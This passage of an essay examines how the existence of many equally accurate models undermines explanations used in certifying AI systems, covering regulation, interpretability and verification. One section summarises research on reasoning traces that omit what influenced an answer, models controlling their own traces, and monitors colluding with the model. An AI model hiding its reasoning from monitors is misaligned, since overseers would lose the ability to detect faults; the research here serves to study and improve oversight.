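A defender of the frozen-model objection can fairly reply that the manufacturer has to repeat its tests on each new version anyway, and could repeat the explanations as well. However, a test usually has a pass mark that the manufacturer and the authority can agree on in advance. It is much harder to agree on how far a feature ranking may change before the device needs another review.

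A change control plan also means that the authority approves a procedure for producing models, including some that do not exist yet. The other good models this procedure could produce are then possible future versions of the product. The objection fails for these models, because an explanation of the first version is not evidence about how the next one will work.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies what an auditor can still guarantee when a model's owner can replace it. The owner tells the auditor which class of models the replacement will come from. The auditor measures a property of the current model, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates, and looks for models in the new class that have the same property. In the harder version of the task, the auditor has to identify all such models.

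This approach works for properties that can be expressed as a number and measured on any model. Ajarra and Basu extend it to prediction error and to errors on deliberately altered inputs. "Uses the right reasons" is not yet such a property. It would be easier for an authority to require each new version to stay within an error limit when the crossing stripes are missing than to require it to have the same explanation as the old one.

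### From the model to the world

After an accident, investigators want to know why the system acted as it did. To answer that, they need an explanation of the model that was in the vehicle, and other models are irrelevant. But they also want to know how to prevent the next accident, which can depend on causes outside the model.

A simple model of an epidemic, which D'Amour and colleagues use to introduce underspecification, shows how different these questions are. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

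dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, and S/N is the share of the population that can still catch it. Early in the epidemic, almost everyone can catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β or D separately.

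Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.25 per day. Two models fit this equally well:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Days infectious, D | 4 | 10 |
| Early growth rate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Growth rate if isolation shortens D by one day | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak, without isolation | 15% | 36% |

Both models are completely transparent. An official using model A would conclude that isolating patients a day sooner slows the epidemic by a third, while an official using model B would conclude that it makes hardly any difference. Both would explain their model correctly, but at most one can be right about the disease. To find out which, they need other evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

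Accident investigators can make the same mistake. Suppose a hospital removes a patient's breathing tube too early after a network recommended it, and a faithful explanation shows that the network based its recommendation on the ventilator's mode. The investigators would still need clinical evidence about the patient to learn whether changing the mode made the patient worse, and tests of other networks to learn whether one trained on the same records would have avoided the error.

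### Performance for individual people

The Rashomon effect may have legal consequences even if nobody explains the model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Act requires providers to report how well a high-risk system performs for individuals as well as overall. It also argues that if half of all equally accurate models would accept a job applicant and half would reject them, none of those models can make a reliable decision about that person.

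They propose measuring this with a conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = (number of good models in the minority) / (number of good models)

The ratio is 0 if all the models agree about a person and 0.5 if they are evenly split. The provider would give deployers a tool to calculate the ratio for each new person, and a human would review cases with a high one.

The calculation may not need many models. On a well-known set of criminal-justice records, 500 decision trees disagreed on 48 percent of people, while the full set of more than two million good trees disagreed on 52 percent. In other experiments, retraining on the same data missed much of the disagreement, so Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend varying the data too. But their definition of "good" can be generous. In an experiment on employment data, they included trees up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was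 right 77.6 percent of the time. Few safety assessors would consider those trees equally good, and a stricter limit would probably reduce the disagreement.

The legal argument is also weaker than it first appears. Frohnapfel and colleagues quote the Act as referring to "specific persons", but the full phrase in both Annex IV and Article 13 is "specific persons or groups of persons". A provider could reasonably read this as allowing separate accuracy figures for groups, such as older and younger patients. Article 13 also requires the information only "when appropriate", and neither provision mentions other models. The researchers acknowledge that the Act does not specify which individuals to assess, and they present conflict ratios as one possible way to comply.

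A low conflict ratio doesn't show that a prediction is right, either. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) stresses that models can agree and still be wrong. If every detector has learned to rely on crossing stripes, they may all miss the same pedestrian on an unmarked road.

Banerjee and colleagues use disagreement to decide which predictions to send to a human expert. Their score combines how clearly a group of good models favours one answer with how much each model's output varies under small changes to its internal representation of the input. They count both wrong predictions let through and correct ones sent for review as mistakes. In tests with language models, using a group of models let far fewer wrong predictions through than using a single model, but sent moderately more cases for review.

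Even when only one model makes the decisions, the others can be used to flag a particular decision as doubtful. This helps only if an expert has time to review the case, which may be possible in a hospital but not in a car approaching a pedestrian.

### Do developers have to disclose unstable explanations?

Caraker and colleagues argue that the AI Act requires providers to disclose that feature rankings may change after retraining. They consider this possibility a "known and foreseeable circumstance" under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, does not support such a broad duty.

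Point (ii) concerns circumstances that may affect the system's expected accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. A change in ranking between equally accurate models does not by itself affect accuracy. The inputs that the certified model uses may well affect its robustness, but they would matter just as much if the ranking never changed.

Caraker and colleagues' quotation of the provision is closer to point (iii), which covers circumstances of use that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Point (iii) supports their argument better, but they would need to connect the ranking to a possible harm. Points (iv) and (vii), on explaining and interpreting the system's output, may also be relevant.

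The case for disclosure is therefore strongest when users see the rankings and act on them. Suppose a sepsis warning system shows nurses the three most important factors for each patient. If an update can reorder those factors, a nurse might mistake the new order for a change in the patient's condition. The provider would have good reason to explain this in the instructions. The case is much weaker if engineers used the rankings only during development.

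Caraker and colleagues go further and suggest that any provider whose model has correlated inputs may be breaking the law by not disclosing the instability. But in their own loan data, some strongly correlated inputs kept the same order after retraining, so correlation alone does not prove there is instability to disclose. They also note that no regulator has reviewed their interpretation.

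## Do reasoning traces or inspection of a network's internals avoid the problem?

Reasoning traces and mechanistic interpretability are newer kinds of explanation that might show a model's reasons more directly than attribution methods do. A reasoning trace is the reasoning a model writes out along with its answer. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find the algorithm a trained network carries out by examining its internal parts. Either could in principle give an assessor something like the written rule that reviewers of ordinary software can read. The assessor could then rely on that rule and worry less about what other training runs would have produced.

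### Driving models that state their reasons

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in camera images and produces text and a planned movement. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, for example, plans 64 points for the car to pass through over the next 6.4 seconds. Along with the path, it outputs a reasoning trace, for instance that the car is slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. Priyadershi and colleagues describe these traces as an action, its target and a reason, in a vocabulary fixed during training.

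A reasoning trace is part of the model's output, so an assessor doesn't have to choose between versions of SHAP. But the model could still generate a trace that says it is braking for a pedestrian while its path depends on the crossing stripes.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work for NVIDIA, measured in *Lost in Fog* how closely Alpamayo R1's reasoning traces and paths change together. They ran the model on 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean images and then under eight disturbances: four levels of noise, two of fog, extra brightness and darkness. They counted a trace as changed if even one word differed from the clean-image trace, but 98.9 percent of the changes affected the action or object named, not just the wording. In one case, the trace changed from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to driving on because nothing needed attention.

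| Trace after the disturbance | Runs | Average change in the planned path |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,525 | 4.1 m |
| Changed | 5,443 | 21.8 m |

Taken literally, the formula combines the differences at all 64 points, so a distance of 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres at each point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The contrast between the two rows is still large.

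Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated a changed trace as an alarm for paths that had moved by more than 5 metres on the same measure. The alarm caught 65 percent of these paths and went off falsely in 10 percent of the other runs. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63 percent and went off falsely in 27 percent of the other runs.

An unchanged trace was only moderate evidence that the path had stayed the same. Across all runs, the path moved by more than 5 metres about 44 percent of the time. The published figures imply that this fell to about 23 percent when the trace was unchanged. Under the heaviest noise, it fell only from 71 to about 55 percent, so the path still moved that far in most runs with an unchanged trace. The model's wording was also just as confident with badly degraded images as with clean ones.

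A car on the road could not use this alarm as it stands, because the car has no clean copy of a foggy image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing traces from successive moments instead, but have not tested this.

They also acknowledge that the link between reason and path is a correlation. Fog could disrupt information that both depend on, even if the text has no influence on the path. In a separate experiment, they stopped the model from writing its reasons, and its average distance from the correct path on clean images rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. This is evidence from an intervention that writing something helps, but the benefit may come from having more text in which to compute rather than from the reasons themselves. A more direct test would keep the images fixed, replace "pedestrian" in the trace with something else, and check whether the path changed.

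The study provides little evidence about the Rashomon effect because it used only one trained model. It also fixed the random seed that determines which words the model picks, so it did not measure how often the same model gives different reasons for the same scene.

If someone did retrain the model, similar traces would not show that the copies worked the same way. Copies trained on the same examples of reasoning might all write "pedestrian", even if some based their steering on the stripes. The traces could then hide differences that a good attribution method would reveal.

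### Do language models report what changed their answers?

Researchers can more easily check whether a trace is faithful in language models, because they can insert the cause of an answer themselves. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a particular answer was correct. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. A faithful trace should then have mentioned the hint, but the traces often did not.

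A model can leave out such an influence because it does not have to write down everything it computes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that could make traces less informative: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what appears in the reasoning. Models that had learned to predict text better before further training were also better at working without written reasoning, and some changes in network design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace.

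OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of how useful traces are, but concludes that more capable models will become harder to monitor through their traces. This matters for certification because OpenAI also describes being able to monitor its models as a core pillar of its safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly reports that the institute's pre-deployment tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems monitorable.

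A trace can also become hard to read. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that this training allows the language of the traces to drift without limit from normal usage, and that restricting the drift also restricts the expected reward a model can achieve. In the paper's experiments, the drift arose when models learned tasks they could not do before this training.

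Developers may be able to repair some of the damage afterwards. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. It made monitoring more effective in all three models they tested whose traces had been deliberately degraded. But a trace can be informative about an output without giving its cause. If a driving model always wrote "pedestrian" before braking for crossing stripes, the word would predict the braking even though the stripes caused it.

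### Traces as warning signals

Supporters of reasoning traces can accept that they are sometimes unfaithful and still want to use them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that every known method of overseeing AI misses some misbehaviour, and recommends monitoring traces alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

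This is a good reply, because a warning signal does not have to fully explain the model's reasons. If a model writes that it will ignore a red light, an operator should stop it even if many of its other traces are misleading. A developer can also measure how often a monitor catches planted faults and how often it raises false alarms, and include those rates in the safety case.

The claim in the safety case would then be about the monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks successful monitoring into five conditions, all of which must hold, and proposes an indicator for each. For instance, even if the trace contains the necessary information, the monitor may be too weak to notice it or may collude with the model. The developer would also have to measure the rates again after retraining, since the retrained model might reveal less in its traces.

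With reasoning traces, an assessor does not have to choose between explanation methods, but the Rashomon effect remains. The same words can accompany different computations, so the assessor needs other evidence to determine which computation took place.

### Finding an algorithm inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that computation directly. They usually try to find a circuit, which is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that accounts for some behaviour, and then work out what each part of it does. They test their explanation by changing some internal values and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

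Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether such tests single out one explanation. They call this the problem of identifiability, a term from statistics. Their main example is a network that must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A car might use this rule to warn of a fault when only one of its two distance sensors reports an obstacle.

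A program can compute this in several ways. One program could check whether at least one sensor reports an obstacle and whether both do, and give the warning if at least one does but not both. Another could check for "lidar only" and "radar only", and give the warning in either case. The two programs always produce the same output, but their intermediate steps differ.

A single neuron's values can fit more than one of these steps perfectly. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when neither sensor reports an obstacle, 0.5 when one does and 0.9 when both do. If an engineer counts values above 0.3 as "on", the neuron detects that at least one sensor has reported an obstacle. If the cut-off is 0.7, it detects that both have.

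Méloux and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for them to list every possible circuit. They tried two common ways of finding an explanation:

| Approach | Test | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | The circuit produces the right outputs by itself, and each neuron's values fit a logical step | 85 circuits, with about 536 readings each on average |
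| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | Changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching neurons | 159 ways of placing two different algorithms in the network |

Together, the two approaches produced more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with each other.

The total probably exaggerates the practical problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm, which may not matter to an assessor. They also did not require circuits to be as small as possible, so some of the 85 may differ only in unimportant connections. But both algorithms they tried in the second approach passed perfectly, so some of the explanations disagreed about what the network computes.

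Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading. The number fell when a network had to learn several logical rules at once, up to four, which suggests that networks with more to compute have fewer alternative explanations. But this does not seem to remove the problem, since in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

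### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation only needs to be useful. If it correctly predicts what the network will do and how engineers can change its behavior, there may be no need to know whether it is the only explanation. They compare this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results.

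The comparison helps, but physicists can prove that the two formulations agree, while engineers usually know only that two circuits agree on the inputs and changes they have tested. Engineers can test every combination of two yes-or-no sensors, but not every scene a pedestrian detector might encounter. In one explanation, the detector might respond to the person, and in another, to the crossing stripes. Both explanations might fit every daytime scene in the test data but make different predictions for a night scene, which is the case the assessor cares about.

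Showing that a network uses a feature is easier than showing that it does not. If engineers find a circuit that responds to crossing stripes, and changing it alters the braking, they have shown that the braking depends on stripes, whatever other circuits exist. But if they disable that circuit and claim that the network no longer uses stripes, they could be wrong, because a circuit they haven't found might also respond to stripes. *Position* (2026), which audits causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated, including that the parts they studied account for every causal pathway and that changing those parts does not activate a dormant circuit elsewhere.

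Researchers could also make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since a rival with one extra neuron might be the correct one. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including the parts it leaves out, and in combining several kinds of test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) agrees that a valid interpretation requires an algorithm that matches the network's causal structure, but argues that the field also needs further theory.

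### Circuits in language models

Results from tiny networks might not carry over to models that people use. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this on three small language models with two-step questions, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital, Paris. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their values with those they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first-step answer, such as "France", to the final answer, such as "Paris". Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

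Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer without the other. An engineer who found only one of them might have reported it as *the* circuit for that question.

Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. This suggests that explanations may be closer to unique when a model is confident, which would help safety cases about clear-cut decisions. The evidence is tentative because Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, and searched for alternatives only among the 12 selected neurons.

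Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can mislead. In a model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while setting random neurons to zero made almost no difference. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals, the answer hardly changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they held information about any particular city. The first test alone might have suggested that they held the model's knowledge of capitals.

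### Would two analysts file the same explanation?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines what would happen if a developer submitted a circuit as technical documentation under the EU AI Act. The test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. Mahale varied seven settings that an analyst has to choose when searching for a circuit, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arose and how many parts it involved.

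Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41 percent of combinations, placed the behaviour in many parts of the early layers. The next most common, produced by 28 percent, placed it in a few parts of the late layers. Mahale proposes that, even under the most lenient standard considered, a statement should be fit to file only if at least 80 percent of reasonable analyses support it, which is far above the 41 percent found here.

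Part of the disagreement was about the size of the circuit. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they pointed to, the statements still differed 27 percent of the time. The figure for random circuits was 38 percent, so the search had found some information about the model.

Mahale found that the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would produce, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. If the circuits had looked different but done the same thing, the choice between them might have mattered little. Mahale reports that Bayat Makou and colleagues did find different-looking circuits that did the same thing, in a study that varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed.

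This answers the objection but also changes what the 73 percent means. Circuits that behave so differently cannot all be good accounts of the same model, so many of the statements probably came from poor circuits. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, counted only explanations that passed their tests perfectly. Mahale's result is better evidence that current methods depend heavily on the analyst's settings than that a model has thousands of equally good explanations. The result also comes from only one small model and one task. In addition, the Act does not require a circuit.

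Mechanistic interpretability moves multiplicity from the choice of model to the choice of explanation. Once the developer has fixed the model, the other good models are irrelevant to how this one works, but the analyst still has to choose a circuit, an interpretation of it and a set of tests. For certification, this freedom creates much the same difficulty as the developer's freedom to choose among good models. If the developer retrains the model, the original multiplicity returns as well, because the new network may contain different circuits.

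The result of an intervention depends less on these choices. Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed concepts in a driving model, which improved its collision avoidance. Another analyst might name those concepts differently but should measure the same improvement after making the same change to the same model.

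## What evidence holds up when many models fit equally well?

A developer who knows that other equally good models exist can still build a strong safety case. One way is to claim only what is true of all these models, and another is to choose a model simple enough for people to read. The developer can also test or monitor the certified model's behavior, or prove facts about it, without explaining the model. These approaches take anywhere from a few minutes of computing to years of driving.

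### Claims that are true of every good model

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes reporting a statement about attribution scores only if it is true of every model in the Rashomon set. The method first keeps the features whose scores have the same sign in all of these models. It then ranks one feature above another only if that order holds in every model, and leaves the other pairs unranked.

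In the car with two distance sensors, the model gives lidar a weight of w and radar a weight of 1 − w. With the stricter tolerance of 0.001, w lies between about 0.28 and 0.72 in every good model. If both sensors report the same above-average distance, the developer can claim that both push the prediction up, because they do so in every good model. The developer can't claim that one sensor matters more, because some good models give lidar more weight and others give radar more. With the looser tolerance of 0.005, the set of good models includes one that ignores lidar, so the developer can no longer claim even that lidar pushes the prediction up.

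A majority vote among models can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three models rank three features as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Requiring all the models to agree may seem too strict, but it prevents such circles.

The main difficulty is finding all the good models, known as the Rashomon set. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) say in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that researchers can compute the complete set for sparse decision trees and linear models, but their own experiments use a sample of models from several standard algorithms. A developer of neural networks will usually have only a sample too.

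A sample of models can still support a limited claim. Suppose a developer trains 100 networks independently and all of them give the pedestrian a positive score. If 3 percent of the networks from this procedure did not, a sample of 100 would include no exceptions only about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The developer can therefore be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of such networks are exceptions. But this covers only the models that the procedure tends to produce, and Marx and colleagues' full search found much more disagreement than retraining did.

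Whether this gap matters depends on the claim. If an authority is approving a plan for retraining a device, the future versions will come from the developer's procedure, so the authority needs a sample of models from that procedure. Supporting the claim that no model can do the task well without using the pedestrian requires the full search.

Reporting ranges, such as model class reliance, has the same limits. Ties are easier to report, but they can mislead. Caraker and colleagues suggest describing correlated features as "interchangeable contributors" and reporting the importance of the group. This would help someone deciding which of two blood tests to keep paying for. It would be dangerous advice about a car that reads only its lidar when a second sensor provides nearly the same information, because only the second sensor can fail without consequences.

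### Averaging explanations with DASH

Another approach is to average the explanations of many models. Caraker and colleagues call their method DASH, for "Diversified Aggregation of SHAP". The full procedure appears in a companion paper by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*:

1. Train 200 boosted-tree models with randomly chosen settings. Each tree may use only 10 to 50 percent of the features, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group.
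2. Discard the models whose performance falls too far below the best one's.
3. Select up to 30 of the rest. Start with the best model, then repeatedly add the one that differs most in its use of features from those already selected.
4. Calculate SHAP scores for each selected model on data that played no part in training or selection, and average them.
5. Measure how much each feature's scores vary between models compared with its average importance. A high value warns that the feature's place in the ranking is unreliable.

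They repeated several methods 50 times on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9 within each group of features, and measured how well the repeated rankings agreed (1 is perfect agreement):

| Method | Agreement between repeated rankings |
|---|---|
| One very large model with about 15,000 trees | 0.938 |
| The best of 30 tuned models | 0.958 |
| Average over 30 models that differ only in random seed | 0.977 |
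| DASH | 0.977 |

A bigger model made the problem worse because each new tree builds on the arbitrary choices of the earlier ones. Simple averaging did as well as DASH in this test, so most of the benefit seems to come from training the models independently. DASH helped much more on a real breast cancer dataset, where it raised agreement from 0.376 to 0.925 and beat simple averaging by 0.063.

Averaging does not remove the effect of the data. In a separate experiment, Caraker and colleagues varied the data sample and the model's random seed independently. The seed accounted for 40.6 percent of the variation in importance scores with a single tuned model and 16.2 percent with DASH, where most of the rest came from the data. If every hospital in the sample had the same unusual practice, all the models could learn it and the averaged scores would look very stable.

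### Are 25 models enough?

Caraker and colleagues claim that averaging over at least 25 models reduces the flip rate, which is how often two features swap places, to below 1 percent. That figure comes from one test on artificial data. In another of their tests on artificial data, averaging over 25 models left flip rates of 3 to 4 percent, compared with 16 to 19 percent for single models.

On the breast cancer data, the least stable pair still swapped places 29.8 percent of the time with groups of 25 models, and never with groups of 50. But only 50 models were trained for this experiment. If each group was drawn without repeats, every group of 50 contained the same models, so the rate had to be zero. Two groups of 25 would also share about half their models on average, so 29.8 percent may be too low.

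Their own theory explains why no single number suits every pair. Let Δ be the difference in average importance between two features, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. The chance that an average over M models puts the pair in the wrong order is approximately

flip rate = Φ(−√M × Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of models needed therefore rises with the square of σ/Δ:

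| Δ/σ | Models for a 5% flip rate | Models for a 1% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.15 | about 120 | about 240 |

The last row matches the estimate for the breast cancer pair. If two features are equally important on average, training more models will not settle their order, and the developer should report a tie. To save computing time, Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and training more only if some pairs remain doubtful.

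### Which model does an average describe?

Even a perfectly stable average has a serious weakness as evidence about a product, because it describes a group of models and only one of them makes the decisions. DASH leaves that deployed model unchanged. Suppose half the good models use only lidar and half use only radar. The average gives the sensors equal credit, which suggests that the car could partly cope if one failed, but no model in the group behaves that way.

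Caraker and colleagues' simulation of loan refusals shows the same problem. They trained 25 models on 10,000 applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. DASH gave every applicant a stable main reason. But a lender uses one model to refuse a loan. If that model relied on salary and DASH's average ranks the bonus first, the applicant receives a reason that had little to do with the refusal.

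Caraker and colleagues accept that if a model uses one of two features that carry nearly the same information and ignores the other, an explanation showing this is legitimate for that model. For work on a deployed model, they recommend reporting its SHAP scores, with a warning about instability, alongside the average across models. In a safety case, the deployed model's own scores should come first, because they describe the product being assessed.

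A developer could also install the whole group and average its outputs. SHAP is linear, so the scores for an averaged output equal the average of the individual models' scores, provided that all the scores are calculated with the same background data and keep their plus and minus signs. The average explanation would then describe the product as accurately as SHAP describes any single model. But a car would have to run a dozen or more detectors at once, and combining models has its own risks. For example, the majority vote among the taxi policies always completed seven trips but always failed at eight.

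Haghighat and colleagues go further and edit the models until their predictions agree. Their main procedure finds the two models that disagree most on a validation set and checks which one does worse where they disagree. It moves that model's predictions towards the correct answers and the group's average, then repeats the process with other pairs. The developer can then train one interpretable model to imitate the edited models.

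Reconciling the models makes it less likely that a person's outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of model. But models can agree on a prediction for different reasons, and Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that reconciling them does not correct an error they all share. Their optional clean-up step, which flips training labels that strongly contradict the models' average prediction, could even hide such an error. Flipping labels may remove mistakes from noisy records, but in a pedestrian detector it might relabel real people in unusual coats, whom every model had missed, as not being pedestrians.

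### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid post-hoc explanations altogether. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) that an explanation that matched the original model in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and users often cannot tell which.

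Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was about as accurate. The simpler model is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of forms with 130 items will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

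The Rashomon effect helps Rudin's case, because if many different models are good, some of them may be simple. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which this is true. The simplest version assumes that the simple models are like a random sample of all the models considered. If 1 percent of all models are good, the chance that none of N simple models is good is about 0.99ᴺ, which falls below 1 percent when N is 459.

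In practice, simple models are not a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. Their more realistic version assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its error only slightly. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that an accurate simple model exists.

However, nobody can measure the set of equally good models that matters most, because it depends on performance on all future cases. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest comparing very different algorithms on the same data. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the set is probably large and it is worth searching for a simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends the same rule of thumb.

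By that rule, the ventilator task looks unpromising. Jia and colleagues' neural network clearly outperformed both logistic regression and a decision tree. Rudin would probably ask how they built the tree. The classic algorithm from 1984 chooses one split at a time and can miss much better trees, while newer programs search for the best small tree as a whole. Rudin also recommends models that add up a separate curve for each input, which can represent a risk that rises with age and then levels off. The comparison doesn't show how well a tree from one of the newer programs or a model of this kind would have done.

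Rudin also limits the argument to problems with noisy outcomes. Two patients with the same records may recover differently, so even an excellent model makes many errors and a simple one can often match it. There is little such noise in whether a photograph contains a chair. Complex neural networks dominate tasks like this, and Rudin says the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. Detecting pedestrians is much more like recognizing a chair than predicting a patient's recovery.

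Some image networks are partly interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that networks that work by comparing cases, or that separate recognisable concepts, can be as accurate as unrestricted ones. A person may be able to follow the last step, such as a comparison between this bird's beak and a stored example, but still not know how the earlier layers turned the image into the features being compared.

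A readable rule can also be one of many that fit equally well. Frohnapfel and colleagues' two million good decision trees were all readable, but they gave conflicting predictions for half the people. Retraining could replace one readable rule with another, just as it can replace one neural network with another.

Readability still gives the assessor an advantage. If a decision tree relies on the ventilator's mode, a doctor can see this and ask for an equally accurate tree that does not. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe this as a shift from asking which model is most accurate to asking "which accurate model should we choose?" The doctor can give a medical reason for the choice and can also read the next version. But the doctor still needs other evidence to know whether the tree will suit patients in a different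 hospital.

### Changing the input and watching the output

Engineers can often settle which of several good models they have by changing the input deliberately. For a pedestrian detector, they could prepare four versions of each scene, with and without the person and with and without the crossing stripes. Four possible detectors would make the car respond as follows:

| Scene | Uses the person | Uses the stripes | Needs both | Needs either |
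|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and stripes | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Person only | Brakes | Drives on | Drives on | Brakes |
| Stripes only | Drives on | Brakes | Drives on | Brakes |
| Neither | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

If people and stripes always appear together in the recordings, the ordinary test contains only the first and last rows, and all four detectors score perfectly. Their results differ only in the two middle rows. Engineers should not stop after removing the stripes alone. With the detector in the last column, the car would still brake for the person, and they might wrongly conclude that the detector ignores stripes.

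A stronger change also makes the two cars easier to tell apart. If engineers add random errors with variance v to the lidar reading, the expected squared error of the distance prediction rises by w²v, where w is the weight on lidar. With v = 0.01, it rises by 0.01 for the lidar-only car and 0.0025 for the car with equal weights, a difference that ordinary noise could easily hide. With v = 1, the increases are 1 and 0.25, so engineers would need far fewer trials to distinguish the cars. Caraker and colleagues find something similar for the related problem of identifying which variable causes another. If an experiment completely breaks the correlation between two variables, the number of trials needed no longer depends on how strong the correlation was.

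An intervention test can have a pass mark, and the developer can repeat it after every retraining. If a car failed in 1 percent of scenes with a person but no stripes, it would pass all of 300 independent scenes only about 5 percent of the time. Passing all 300 therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 1 percent for scenes of that kind.

If engineers edit the stripes out of a photograph to test a network, they may leave smudges that affect it more than the missing stripes do, so some tests need a real road. Engineers also can't test every combination of conditions. With 20 conditions that can each be present or absent, there are more than a million versions of a scene. Someone has to choose which ones to try, and the tests won't include conditions that nobody has thought of.

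### Proving a stated property

Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The developer states a property, for example that no change below a certain size to an image can make the detector miss the pedestrian. A program searches for a counterexample. One common approach divides the inputs into regions and calculates limits on the output in each. If the limits satisfy the property, the program can discard the region; otherwise, it divides the region further. The search ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time available.

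In the sensor model, if the lidar reading is wrong by at most 1 unit, the prediction changes by at most w, the weight on lidar. This proves that a car with equal weights meets the requirement "a lidar error of 1 changes the prediction by no more than 0.75" whatever is on the road, while the lidar-only car does not.

If the model class is simple enough, a proof can also cover the whole Rashomon set. Under the stricter tolerance, no good model gives lidar a weight above about 0.72, so all of them meet the requirement. A manufacturer could retrain its model without repeating the proof, as long as the new version came from the same class and stayed within the tolerance. This would be unusually strong evidence, because the requirement would be met whichever good model the manufacturer chose.

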